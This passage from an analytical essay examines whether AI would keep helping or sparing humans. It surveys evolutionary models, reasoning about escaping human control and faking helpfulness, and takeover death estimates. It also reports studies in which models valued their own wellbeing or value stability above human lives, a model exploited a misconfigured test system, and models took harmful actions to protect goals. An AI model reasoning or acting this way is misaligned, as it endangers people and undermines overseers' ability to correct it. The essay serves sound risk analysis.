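| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with perfect judgment, the share reaches zero when the lineage's own capacity is 20.4% of what people provide. So AI can rely on people for most of its recovery and still have no evolutionary reason to help them.

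People could also reward helpful AI in normal times, with money or computing power. If the reward makes up for what the AI loses by helping, selection favours helping all the time, however rare failures are. In the example, a bonus worth 10% of an instance's earnings would be enough. This is the paper's most hopeful result, and customers already pay for useful systems. But customers sometimes pay for things that harm everybody else, and people can keep offering rewards only while they have something useful to AI.

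### How much help would people need to survive?

Selection can favour some help without favouring enough. In the model, the human population's growth rate per generation is

γ_H + Λ(ν)[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

Here γ_H is the rate at which people would multiply without AI, β₊ is the good that helpful AI does, and β₋ is the harm that the rest does. Λ measures how exposed people are to AI, and rises with ν, the number of instances per person. If exposure can rise no higher than Λ∞, people need the helpful share to exceed

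f_req = (β₋ − γ_H/Λ∞)/(β₊ + β₋)

Suppose the human population would grow at a rate of 0.25 per generation (about 1% a year) without AI, and Λ∞, β₊ and β₋ are all 1. Then f_req is 0.375, meaning an AI lineage must help at least 37.5% of the time for people to survive. If it helps only 20% of the time, the human population shrinks by about 30% per generation once AI is abundant. For people to survive at 20%, AI would have to do 2.75 times as much good when it helps as it does harm when it doesn't.

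This threshold decides the outcome if AI can outgrow people without their help, which Lo and Zhao write as

M[p ln h_A + (1 − p) ln m] > γ_H

where M is the number of AI generations in a human one. When this holds and the favoured share is above f_req, both populations grow without limit. When the share is below f_req, people die out.

The condition is easy to meet when AI grows quickly. With M at 50 and the other figures as before, AI would meet it even if only one instance in a hundred million could recover alone, provided there were enough instances for one to survive. Growth of 50% per generation soon makes up for a rare disaster. The condition is much harder to meet when growth is slower. At 5% per generation, about 12% of instances would have to recover.

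### How AI could stop needing to help

An AI lineage can insure itself by building spare data centres and repair robots. In the example, each unit of growth it gives up to help people returns 10 units of restoration. Selection favours only helping people if a unit put into the lineage's own backups returns 9, but favours only building backups if better technology raises that return to 11. The lineage still gives up 2% of its growth as insurance, but none of it goes to people. They may have little warning, because the help they receive may barely decline beforehand.

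Human help can also be spread too thinly to protect people. Suppose an AI lineage can restore itself 2% as well as people can, and selection favours helping people 18% of the time. If AI then multiplies elevenfold while the number of human repairers stays the same, each instance gets an eleventh as much human help. The lineage's own capacity is then 22% of what people provide, and selection no longer favours helping them at all, even though AI has become no better at repairs. At one doubling a year, this would take about three and a half years. The argument applies to work like replacing cables, but not to software fixes, because one fix can restore any number of copies.

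People may also fail to tell good AI systems from bad ones because judging them takes effort, and everyone benefits from well-behaved AI whether or not they made that effort. In the model, people who don't make the effort do slightly better than those who do, and eventually replace them. With the same figures, at least 71% of people would have to judge perfectly if the rest restored instances at random. Human evolution is far too slow to be the main concern, but people can learn within a week to leave the work to others. A government could solve this by taxing everyone to pay for inspectors, though countries might still leave the work to one another.

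Humans also depend on AI. If a bank or hospital can't function without an AI system, its managers will restore that system after a failure, however badly it behaved. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Fallback systems, rehearsed procedures for switching over and staff who still know how to do the work would all make shutdown easier.

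Staying able to manage without AI costs money and looks wasteful when AI rarely fails. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao find that the share of people who stay prepared tends towards the chance of an AI failure in their generation divided by the fraction of their growth they give up to be prepared. If the chance is 10% and they give up 30% of their growth, only a third of people stay prepared. More reliable AI therefore leaves fewer people able to withhold their help.

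Punishing unhelpful AI, for example by refusing to deploy it, works only if the punishment is neither too weak nor too strong. In one of the paper's examples, helping people reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%, escaping human control reduces it by 20%, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten. If the punishment cuts growth by less than about 12%, systems that ignore people grow fastest. If it cuts growth by more than about 56%, systems that fake helpfulness grow fastest, because genuinely helpful ones lose too much when inspectors misjudge them. Punishment also has to continue. If helping reduces growth by 5% and people stop both punishing and rewarding AI, helpful lineages shrink to about 8% of their former size relative to unhelpful ones within 50 AI generations.

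### When AI can't recover without people

In the model, people cannot die out if AI cannot restore itself. When AI harms people and their numbers fall, they can restore less of it, so each failure destroys more AI. With less AI, there is less harm, and the human population recovers. In one simulation, people need AI to help 32% of the time, but it helps only 20% of the time. Human numbers fall, AI collapses, people recover, and then AI grows back.

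AI's dependence on humans guarantees very little about how people would live, or how many of them there would be. The smallpox virus depended entirely on humans and never came close to wiping them out, but it killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that smallpox is also the only infectious disease humans have eradicated. It therefore isn't safe to assume that people could get rid of something harmful that depends on them once it had spread.

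The result also holds only if the help AI gets from humans shrinks as the human population shrinks. If AI needed only 10,000 technicians, everyone else could die without weakening it, and AI's dependence on humans would protect only those technicians.

Once AI has some ability to restore itself, the outcome can depend on luck. More people can give AI more help, which makes treating them well more worthwhile for AI, which lets their numbers grow further. The same loop can also shrink the population. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from identical starting conditions, and people got ahead within ten human generations in 52% of them. Frequent early AI breakdowns can save humanity in this model. In one run, five failures in the first human generation held AI back long enough for people to multiply. In another, AI had only one failure, outgrew people, and drove them towards extinction.

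### Does the model resemble the real world?

The weakest assumption is that human population growth depends so simply on how AI behaves. The equation leaves out land, food and energy, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they did not derive it from production or consumption. The good outcome, in which both populations grow forever, is impossible on one planet.

Helpful AI also takes up land and energy, so β₊ should be the good an instance does minus the harm from the land and energy it uses. As land runs out, β₊ could fall below zero, and then no share of helpful AI would be enough. The same problem appears in the Lotka–Volterra equations when the machine population gets too big. The model is better evidence about whether AI has a reason to help people than about whether that help would keep them alive.

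It also assumes that the human population would grow if AI left people alone, meaning γ_H is positive. Many countries already have too few births to replace their populations. If γ_H were negative, people would need even more help from AI.

As Boudry and Friederich point out, people choose which AI systems to keep, so it matters who chooses. After an outage, the engineers who bring a model back usually work for the company that sells it, and restore it because it makes money. This favours helpful AI only to the extent that what is profitable is also good for the public. In the example, people have to judge correctly at least 86% of the time for selection to favour any help, and choosing by profit may not be that accurate.

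Selection is also slow. In simulations that start when people lose control of AI, AI lineages typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to settle near the behaviour that selection favoured. At two generations a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years. For the next few decades, what developers train AI to do should matter much more than selection, for better or worse.

The threshold of a fifth depends on each instance acting independently, so that a lineage can mix helpful and unhelpful behaviour. Copies of one system might well act together instead, in which case the lineage must choose between always helping and never helping. Lo and Zhao give a formula for when helping wins. With perfect judgment and the example's figures, helping wins only until the lineage can restore itself 0.6% as well as people can. AI that plans ahead could be worse still, because it could help people while it needed them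 and meanwhile prepare to do without them.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of plausible values, with no rewards in normal times and no autonomous restoration. The favoured share exceeded what people need in 2.4% of them. Shifting all four main ranges in people's favour raised the figure to 99.7%, and adding a reward of 20% to the original ranges raised it to 36%. These results suggest that dependence alone protects people only in fairly special circumstances, but they aren't probabilities of survival, since nobody knows the real values.

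### A more optimistic model

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) starts from mutualism, in which two species each benefit from the other, like bees and flowers. In its model, every person and AI system has a list of things it supplies and a list of things it needs, such as data, energy or maintenance. The model scores from 0 to 1 how well each side's supplies match the other's needs, then averages the two scores, and a higher average means both sides gain more.

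People should worry about the case where AI supplies everything they need and they supply nothing AI needs. The scores are then 1 and 0, but the average is 0.5, which hides the imbalance. In the formal model, both sides still gain from the relationship. Lo and Zhao's model handles this case better because AI's reason to help people disappears as it learns to do without them.

Chakraborty also proves that the system settles into a single stable state if the forces that dampen change, including governance, outweigh the mutual benefits that amplify it. Chakraborty calls this state a "coexistence equilibrium", but the proof would hold even if people were badly off in it.

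The simulations are more informative, though they use a simpler version of the model that tracks human welfare, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state in which neither side gained much. The outcome depended mainly on how developed AI was at the start. Moderate governance scored 0.99 on an index of coexistence that runs to about 1. No governance scored 0.32, and excessive governance scored 0.35 because it stifled AI. Chakraborty didn't fit the model to real data, so the percentages are a poor guide to the real odds. Like Lo and Zhao's results on penalties, though, the simulations suggest that tighter control isn't always safer.

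According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could merge, much as the ancestors of our cells merged with free-living bacteria whose descendants now release energy from food inside them. They think it is hard to predict whether the change would be beneficial. Those bacteria can't leave because they have lost most of the genes they would need to live alone, but an AI could presumably redesign itself to regain whatever it had lost.

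### What does AI still need people for?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep running and multiplying if every human died. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, and Lee doesn't object to the figure.

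Many of the people who would be hardest for AI to replace work in the chip industry. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a chain of stages that can't substitute for one another. It singles out the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, TSMC in Taiwan for making and packaging the most advanced chips, and a few Korean and American firms for high-speed memory.

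Much of the knowledge that keeps chip factories running isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip factories can't keep up with demand, and that sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is plausible while AI can still learn from the people in the factories, but an AI that had just killed those people would have much less reason to be confident that it could keep production going.

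AI also needs a lot of electricity and cooling. A large data centre draws tens to hundreds of megawatts, and its demand can change fast enough to strain the grid. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that such physical constraints now limit AI more than computing does. An AI agent may be able to fix a bad software update by itself, but a person still has to replace a burnt-out transformer.

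There aren't enough skilled workers to build the planned AI data centers. *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (Killian, 2026) reports that the shortage could slow construction despite billions in funding. *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds* (Kalser, 2026) relays a staffing company's advice to recruit from telecoms and power grids. If robots could do this work at a reasonable price, companies with this much money and in such a hurry to build would surely be buying them.

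AI's dependence on electricians and other tradespeople raises their pay, but it can make life more expensive for others, including people who want a house. Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026), in *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*, report that data centres are pushing up wages in the skilled trades and raising costs for homes and businesses. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*, reports that where data centre construction is booming, tradespeople's pay is rising faster than pay in homebuilding.

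The protection from AI's dependence on humans also covers only a small part of humanity. If AI needs 30 million people, it needs about 0.4% of the world's population. Even if each of them needed ten others to feed, house and teach them, the total would be about 4%.

### How fast are robots taking over?

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026). At that rate, the number would double every eight years. Most of these robots repeat a few movements in one place and couldn't climb a telephone pole or crawl under a floor to connect a cable.

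Humanoid robots are meant to do that sort of job, and their numbers are growing much faster. Manufacturers shipped about 18,000 in 2025, six times as many as in 2024, for around $440 million, according to IDC figures reported by CGTN (2026). That is about $24,000 each, less than the price of the $30,000 robot that Binder expects to pay for itself in six weeks. Since businesses aren't buying humanoid robots by the million, the obstacle must be what the robots can do or how long they last.

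Global humanoid robot shipments reached about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). TechNode puts the share used for industrial and commercial purposes above 70%, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* finds that entertainment, research and collecting training data make up more than 60%. Both could be right if entertainment, such as dancing at a shopping centre, counts as commercial use. Either way, few of these robots seem to be keeping data centres running.

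TechNode also reports a projection of 60,000 robot shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which implies growth of about 70% a year. If that pace continued after 2030 and no robots wore out, there would be about 30 million by the end of 2036, roughly the number of people Cotra thinks AI needs now. If each robot lasted only a year, the total wouldn't reach 30 million until about 2038. Both estimates extend a trend that has barely begun a long way into the future, and both assume that one robot can replace one person, which Lee doubts.

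Lee thinks robot hands are far worse than human ones, and that a robot which needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth having. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on pavements and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. He also expects businesses to prefer simple machines that do 99% of a job, with a person nearby for the rest. Those jobs are spread from Chilean mines to Taiwanese factories, so doing the last 1% could keep millions of people indispensable. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, and AI companies are improving the brains fastest.

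Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* gives five years as a possibility. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens in the next 20 and a 10% to 20% chance that it never does. They largely agree on what would change their minds: how many humanoid robots companies make, how much the robots cost, and how easy they are to repair. Cotra also wants someone to map the whole supply chain and count the people AI still needs at each stage.

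The number of people AI still needs matters more than the date it becomes fully self-sufficient, because most people could lose their protection long before then. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can replace them, but that this would take tens of millions of people. Cotra worries about the point at which AI needs only a few thousand, because it might find that many willing helpers or force that many to work.

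## If AI held all the power, how much would it have to care for humans to live?

Once AI can maintain its own power stations and chip factories, and no army can stop it, people stay alive only if it wants them to, or wants something that their survival would bring. Most writers on this case accept that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone, but they disagree about how likely complete indifference is. This matters because keeping eight billion people alive would take so little of such an AI's resources that even a faint preference for doing so might be enough.

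### Complete indifference

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines an AI that neither likes nor dislikes people. It has other goals, and more energy and materials help it achieve them. As it expands, it takes the sunlight and climate that people need to live. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people "tend to die as a side effect".

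A common reply is that the Sun and the asteroids offer far more than the Earth does. Soares answers that the AI doesn't have to choose. It can take living things as well, as long as burning them yields more energy than collecting them takes. He recalls, without having checked for years, that a square metre of plants and animals holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same spot. That is roughly right for land. The world's plants contain around 450 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about as much energy as the continents receive from the Sun in a week. An AI that spared them all would therefore give up a small but real amount of energy.

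Soares also thinks an indifferent AI would kill people to prevent rivals. Humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a real threat to the first. He expects killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone forever.

Yudkowsky argues that wealth alone doesn't make anyone generous. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output by leaving a gap to keep Earth lit. The French businessman Bernard Arnault has about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77. He would hardly notice losing it, but a stranger who asks him for $77 still won't get it. Even if he gave $77 each to causes picked at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that. People can't count on trading their work for sunlight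 either, because comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that their work is worth more than the sunlight they need.

This argument requires at least one AI that wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that keeps trying when a problem is hard. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 was told to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. o1 found a misconfigured part of the test system, started the program itself and made it print the answer. This is good evidence that training produces persistence, but an AI can persist at a task it was given without wanting all the sunlight.

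Keeping people alive could cost far less than $77. Human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, so Arnault's equivalent would be less than a twentieth of a cent. Growing food takes much more energy than the food contains, but even if it took a hundred times as much, he would pay less than four cents. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that the amount is trivial and gives the same answer, that the AI would spare the energy only if it cared about the result.

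### What would sparing people cost?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that it matters a great deal how many resources an AI would give up by letting humans live. He guesses that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. If the gain is that small, almost any preference about people, for or against, would outweigh it.

Christiano thinks an AI that kept humans alive would mostly lose time. An AI that built as fast as it could would probably wreck the Earth's climate well before it enclosed the Sun. To keep the planet habitable, it would have to build more slowly here or move its industry into space sooner. Christiano guesses that this would delay it by closer to a month than a year.

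A month's delay matters because the universe is expanding, which carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The region a spacecraft could ever get to shrinks by roughly one part in five billion a year, so waiting a month loses about one part in 60 billion of it.

A month may be too optimistic, since a space industry that doubled once a year might need fourteen years to catch up with industry on Earth. But even that delay would mean a loss of only about three parts in a billion.

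People spend far more than a trillionth of the world's income, which is around $100 a year, on things they care little about. Christiano's examples are protecting the environment, being considerate towards fictional characters, and respecting gods that most of the people concerned don't believe in.

He thinks guarding against rivals would take few resources too. A full-time AI guard with human-level ability for every person on Earth would use at most about 120 watts per person, based on Binder's mid-range figures for AI servers. That is barely more than a person's own body uses. Soares is right that killing people would be easier than watching them, but the difference is tiny for an AI with a star's energy available.

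An AI that cared slightly about humans could spare their lives without giving them anything else. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 Redwood Research essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives a numerical example. In it, an AI counts killing one person as −1, giving humans a star to use as +10, and using the star itself as +1,000. Killing eight billion people then scores −8 billion, which is as bad as losing eight million stars. The AI would give up a small galaxy rather than kill everyone, but it would never let people have even one star, because it values its own use of the star a hundred times more.

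An AI with a faint enough preference for human survival might keep people alive without leaving them the Earth, because other ways of keeping them alive would take fewer resources. Greenblatt thinks leaving the planet in good condition would probably take less than a billionth of all resources. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth. Greenblatt counts a scan as death if the person wouldn't agree to it after thinking it over.

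### Caring about something like people

Soares replied to Christiano that he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he doubts that it would care about the people who are actually alive. Humans who set out to preserve nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, and change the animals until little of the original was left. An AI that was fond of humanity in a similar way might replace people with improved copies, which Soares counts as killing them.

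He also thinks an AI could ruin people by giving them what they ask for. If it granted everyone's wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would still be alive and well afterwards. It also isn't clear what such an AI should do for a baby, whose wishes don't include growing up.

Christiano responds by imagining humans meeting a weaker species that can talk. If the creatures objected to the help offered as strongly as they would to being murdered, most people would try something else, and they would need very little philosophy to notice the objection. Soares might be right that a well-meaning AI would get many details wrong over thousands of years, but not killing people who clearly don't want to die is one of the easier things to get right. After a long exchange, Soares said he had moved somewhat towards expecting an AI to preserve existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred.

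The two sides also disagree about where concern for weaker creatures comes from. Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to about ten accidents of our history. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours, lived among relatives and understood others by imagining themselves in their place. AI doesn't share that history, so he expects it not to be kind. Christiano thinks the length of the list supports the opposite conclusion. If kindness depended on a single accident with an even chance of happening, half of all intelligent species would lack it, but if ten such accidents each independently added a little, only about one species in a thousand would have none.

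Companies also train AI to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward it for being kind to users. Yudkowsky expects this to produce odd substitutes for kindness, just as evolution left people with a taste for ice cream, which didn't exist when our appetites evolved. But evolution also left people with kindness to strangers and animals, so it is hard to see how anyone could be nearly certain that training will produce only substitutes. Christiano accepts one argument against AI staying kind, which is that evolution shaped people's kindness before they were clever enough to see through it, whereas companies keep training AI as it gets cleverer. If kindness made an AI do worse in training, long enough training would remove it.

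Even lasting concern for humans might leave them with very little. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AIs able to keep their values from drifting could preserve humanity indefinitely, since this would take a trivial share of their resources, but that people would never regain power.

An AI might also keep people alive, or at least store records of their brains, because it expects other civilisations to offer something in return. These could include civilisations it could never meet but whose choices it might try to predict. Greenblatt takes this idea seriously, while Soares finds a sale to aliens plausible but considers trade without any contact "mumbojumbo".

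### What could outweigh slight concern?

Christiano's figures assume an AI that discounts the future very little. At an annual discount rate of ρ, delaying everything by a month reduces the future's value by a fraction 1 − e^(−ρ/12).

| Discount rate per year | Cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 part in 240 |
| 0.1% | 1 part in 12,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 part in 1.2 million |
| 0, but galaxies slip out of reach | 1 part in 60 billion |

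An AI with an annual discount rate of 0.1% would be very patient by human standards, but it would still lose about 80,000 times as much from a month of building nothing as from giving up a billionth of its resources. To accept that delay for people's sake, it would have to care about them a good deal more than slightly. Greenblatt adds that impatient AI is less likely to take over, since it would gain less from a plan that takes years and would be more willing to accept a deal now.

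A race between AI systems could be worse. Suppose two of them control equal amounts of industry, and each doubles its industry every month. If one pauses for a month to protect the climate, the other ends up twice as large, and the first one's share falls from a half to a third. Even if industry doubled only once a year, its share would fall to about 48.6%. That is nearly 3% less than it would otherwise have had, a loss more than a billion times what a patient AI with no rivals would lose from a month's delay. And if the larger AI could then conquer the smaller one, the smaller one might lose everything by pausing.

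If two competing AI systems both paused, neither would lose any of its share. So a race would kill people only if the systems couldn't make or enforce an agreement to slow down. Each would have a reason to cheat. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage so quickly that any such conflict would be short. The risk of such conflict complicates the case for protecting people through a law shared by many AI systems, because those systems would also be competing with each other.

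AI might also kill people in order to win power. Suppose that releasing a deadly virus would raise an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 90% to 91%. Sparing people would then mean giving up a hundredth of what it hoped to gain, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. An AI barely strong enough to win would be the most dangerous, because it would have the most to gain from threats and killing, while an overwhelmingly strong one could take control without them. Failed attempts could also kill many people, and if many rogue systems existed, it would be more likely that at least one of them would benefit from a pandemic. But killing could backfire, because an AI might still need human allies during a takeover.

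Finally, an AI might care slightly and never act on it. People and organisations are bad at acting on minor wishes unrelated to their other work, even when doing so would take little effort. A shipping company's directors may all be fond of a rare seabird but never get round to moving a route to protect it. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible but unlikely for an AI that was reorganising the whole planet anyway.

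### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI took over, starting with deaths from industrial expansion. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%, and the chance that impatience, races or mistakes stop the AI from acting on that motive at 20%. The chance that people survive for this reason is then 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%. But he also gives a 30% chance that the AI cares much more, placing over a thousandth of its concern on human survival. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15% and raises the chance of survival to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which raises the chance of survival a little further and leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large part of humanity.

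He then adds two other causes.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | With extinction included, about 30% of people die on average |
| AI that wants people dead, or changes them beyond recognition | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

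The chance of escaping extinction from all three is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of extinction. Greenblatt rounds this to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 0.75 × 0.35, or 26%. In total, about half of everyone now alive would die on average.

Greenblatt counts people as dead if they are changed so drastically, without their informed consent, that they become someone very different, so the calculation doesn't avoid Soares's objection by counting a facsimile as a survivor. Extinction means that AI causes every human to die within 300 years of the takeover.

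The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that AI would care at least slightly. The reader who devised the example with the stars puts that chance at no more than 10% to 15%, most of it from the possibility of trade with aliens. Using 15% instead of 85% lowers the chance of surviving industrial expansion from 72% to 13%. Nobody has a good way to choose between the two figures. One commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, lowered it to about a third after a bit more thought, and later settled on perhaps 20%.

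Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and doubts that the exact figure should change what anyone does. That seems right for people deciding whether to worry about a takeover, since a one-in-four chance of extinction is already intolerable. The calculation is more useful for showing which dangers an AI's slight concern for people can remove. If that concern were certain and never failed, the risk in the first row of the table would disappear, but most of the deaths from the takeover itself would remain.

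### Few deaths or nearly everyone?

The researcher John Clark Levin agrees with parts of this approach but expects an outcome near one extreme or the other. He thinks it unlikely that half of humanity will die and the other half survive.

One reason is that governments would fight back if factories began to boil the oceans. They would either stop the AI before it gained a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die by accident, the AI would have to care enough to spare the survivors but too little to prevent the deaths, and Levin considers that range narrow.

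Levin also points out that societies hold together under attack until their defences fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they run out of beds and staff. An army can protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated. He expects that people would either detect and stop a hostile superintelligence early or lose the hospitals, power grids and supply chains that might have saved some of them.

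Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. A crash kills about half the passengers only within a small range of speeds and angles. Levin thinks a superintelligence would kill half of humanity only within a similarly small range of abilities and intentions.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh the downsides of its actions as calmly as Greenblatt assumes. He says that when today's models defy people, they have often taken on a delusional or openly malicious character. An AI like that might kill everyone even if doing so caused it great harm.

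His overall forecast, which includes futures without a takeover, gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die. That figure follows if takeovers account for all of the 29% and the 8%, and the outcomes in the 8% kill half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4)/37 is 89%. So his forecast leaves almost no room for a takeover that kills few people, and the 63% mostly covers futures without a takeover.

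The airliner comparison is weaker than it looks, because a crash subjects everyone on board to much the same forces at once, while people are spread over a whole planet, with different climates, governments and stocks of food. Defeated peoples have also often survived in large numbers, as about three-quarters of the Cherokee and Navajo did when the US Army drove them from their land. In both cases the winners stopped killing once they had what they wanted. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, because survivors who could build another superintelligence would threaten the AI more than defeated tribes threatened the United States.

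### How do today's models value human lives?

Researchers can't test an all-powerful AI, but they can ask current models to choose between human lives and other things. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of the two they preferred. They repeated each question with the options swapped. Then they gave every outcome x an average utility μ and a spread σ that best fitted the answers:

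P(the model prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, the model picks the outcome with the higher average utility 84% of the time. The larger models fitted this formula well, whereas a model that answered at random or kept contradicting itself would fit it badly. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes tested formed a loop, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

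The researchers compared lives by fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to a model's answers about N people of each kind. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, the model values one life there as much as ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of certain people. The same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

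Larger models were more strongly opposed to AI gaining power by force, which is reassuring, though a few capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, which is a concern if those values turn out to be wrong.

Later work suggests that the exact exchange rates mean little. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models similar choices while they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task at all. The broad ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and the amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's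 values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

Survival, though, depends on whether the AI puts any weight at all on living people, and whether something else could outweigh them all. Factors of two or ten in how it values different lives hardly matter. An AI that valued an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one would still spare both if sparing everybody took a billionth of its resources.

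In a 2026 experiment, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* used reinforcement learning to write passages that models would prefer to almost anything else. The winning passage for one model describes sunlight through leaves, newly baked bread and a loved one's hand. In contrived settings, models chose to receive text of this kind rather than save a human life. Nobody would find such a passage by chance, so the result is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. But it fits Soares's worry about facsimiles fairly well. A model that learned its preferences from human writing may rank a description of a happy human life above an actual human being, and a superintelligence would be far better than these researchers at finding what best satisfied its preferences.

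Other tests give models a job. In *ManagerBench* (2025), a model manages something like a farm's harvesting machines and can meet its targets only by choosing an option that harms people. Models that chose the harmful option often described the harm accurately first but gave it too little weight, arguing that efficiency or competition mattered more. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) places agents in a conflict over survival, where they can share scarce resources fairly, give some to others, or take more in a way that harms humans.

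Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested how one model, Qwen2.5-32B, weighs a goal against a harm. They scored each goal and harm by having the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms. The harms ranged from short delays to a hundred deaths. They then made the model choose between losing a goal and doing a harm. Simply adding the effects of the two scores explained more than half of the variation in its choices, measured in log-odds. If a more important goal added 2 to the log-odds of doing harm, a model that would otherwise do the harm 10% of the time would do it 45% of the time, and one that would otherwise do it 1% of the time would do it 7% of the time.

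If stronger AI weighed things in the same way, a sufficiently important goal could justify any harm. But even a weak objection to killing could prevail when very little was at stake, as Christiano argues about a patient AI that has already won. During a takeover or a race, the same objection would have to outweigh much more.

A low rate of harm in a test can also have an unimpressive cause. Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate into two parts:

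rate of harmful actions = chance of reaching a decision × chance of choosing harm once there

A 5% rate of harm could come from a model that always reaches a decision and refuses 19 times in 20, or from one that reaches a decision in a tenth of its runs and chooses harm in half of those. When the model had to work through a simulated task, the rate was low mostly because many runs never reached a decision. A more capable model would presumably reach one more often, so its rate of harm could rise even if its values stayed the same.

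Tests like these are decent evidence that training on human writing gives AI some regard for human life, so complete indifference looks less likely than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. They are weak evidence about how much of that regard would survive in an AI that could redesign itself, or about an AI that answered politely because it knew it was being tested. Yudkowsky points out that people who seem to lack ambition have never actually been offered the universe, and likewise no current model has had a real choice between sparing humanity and taking a billionth more of the universe.
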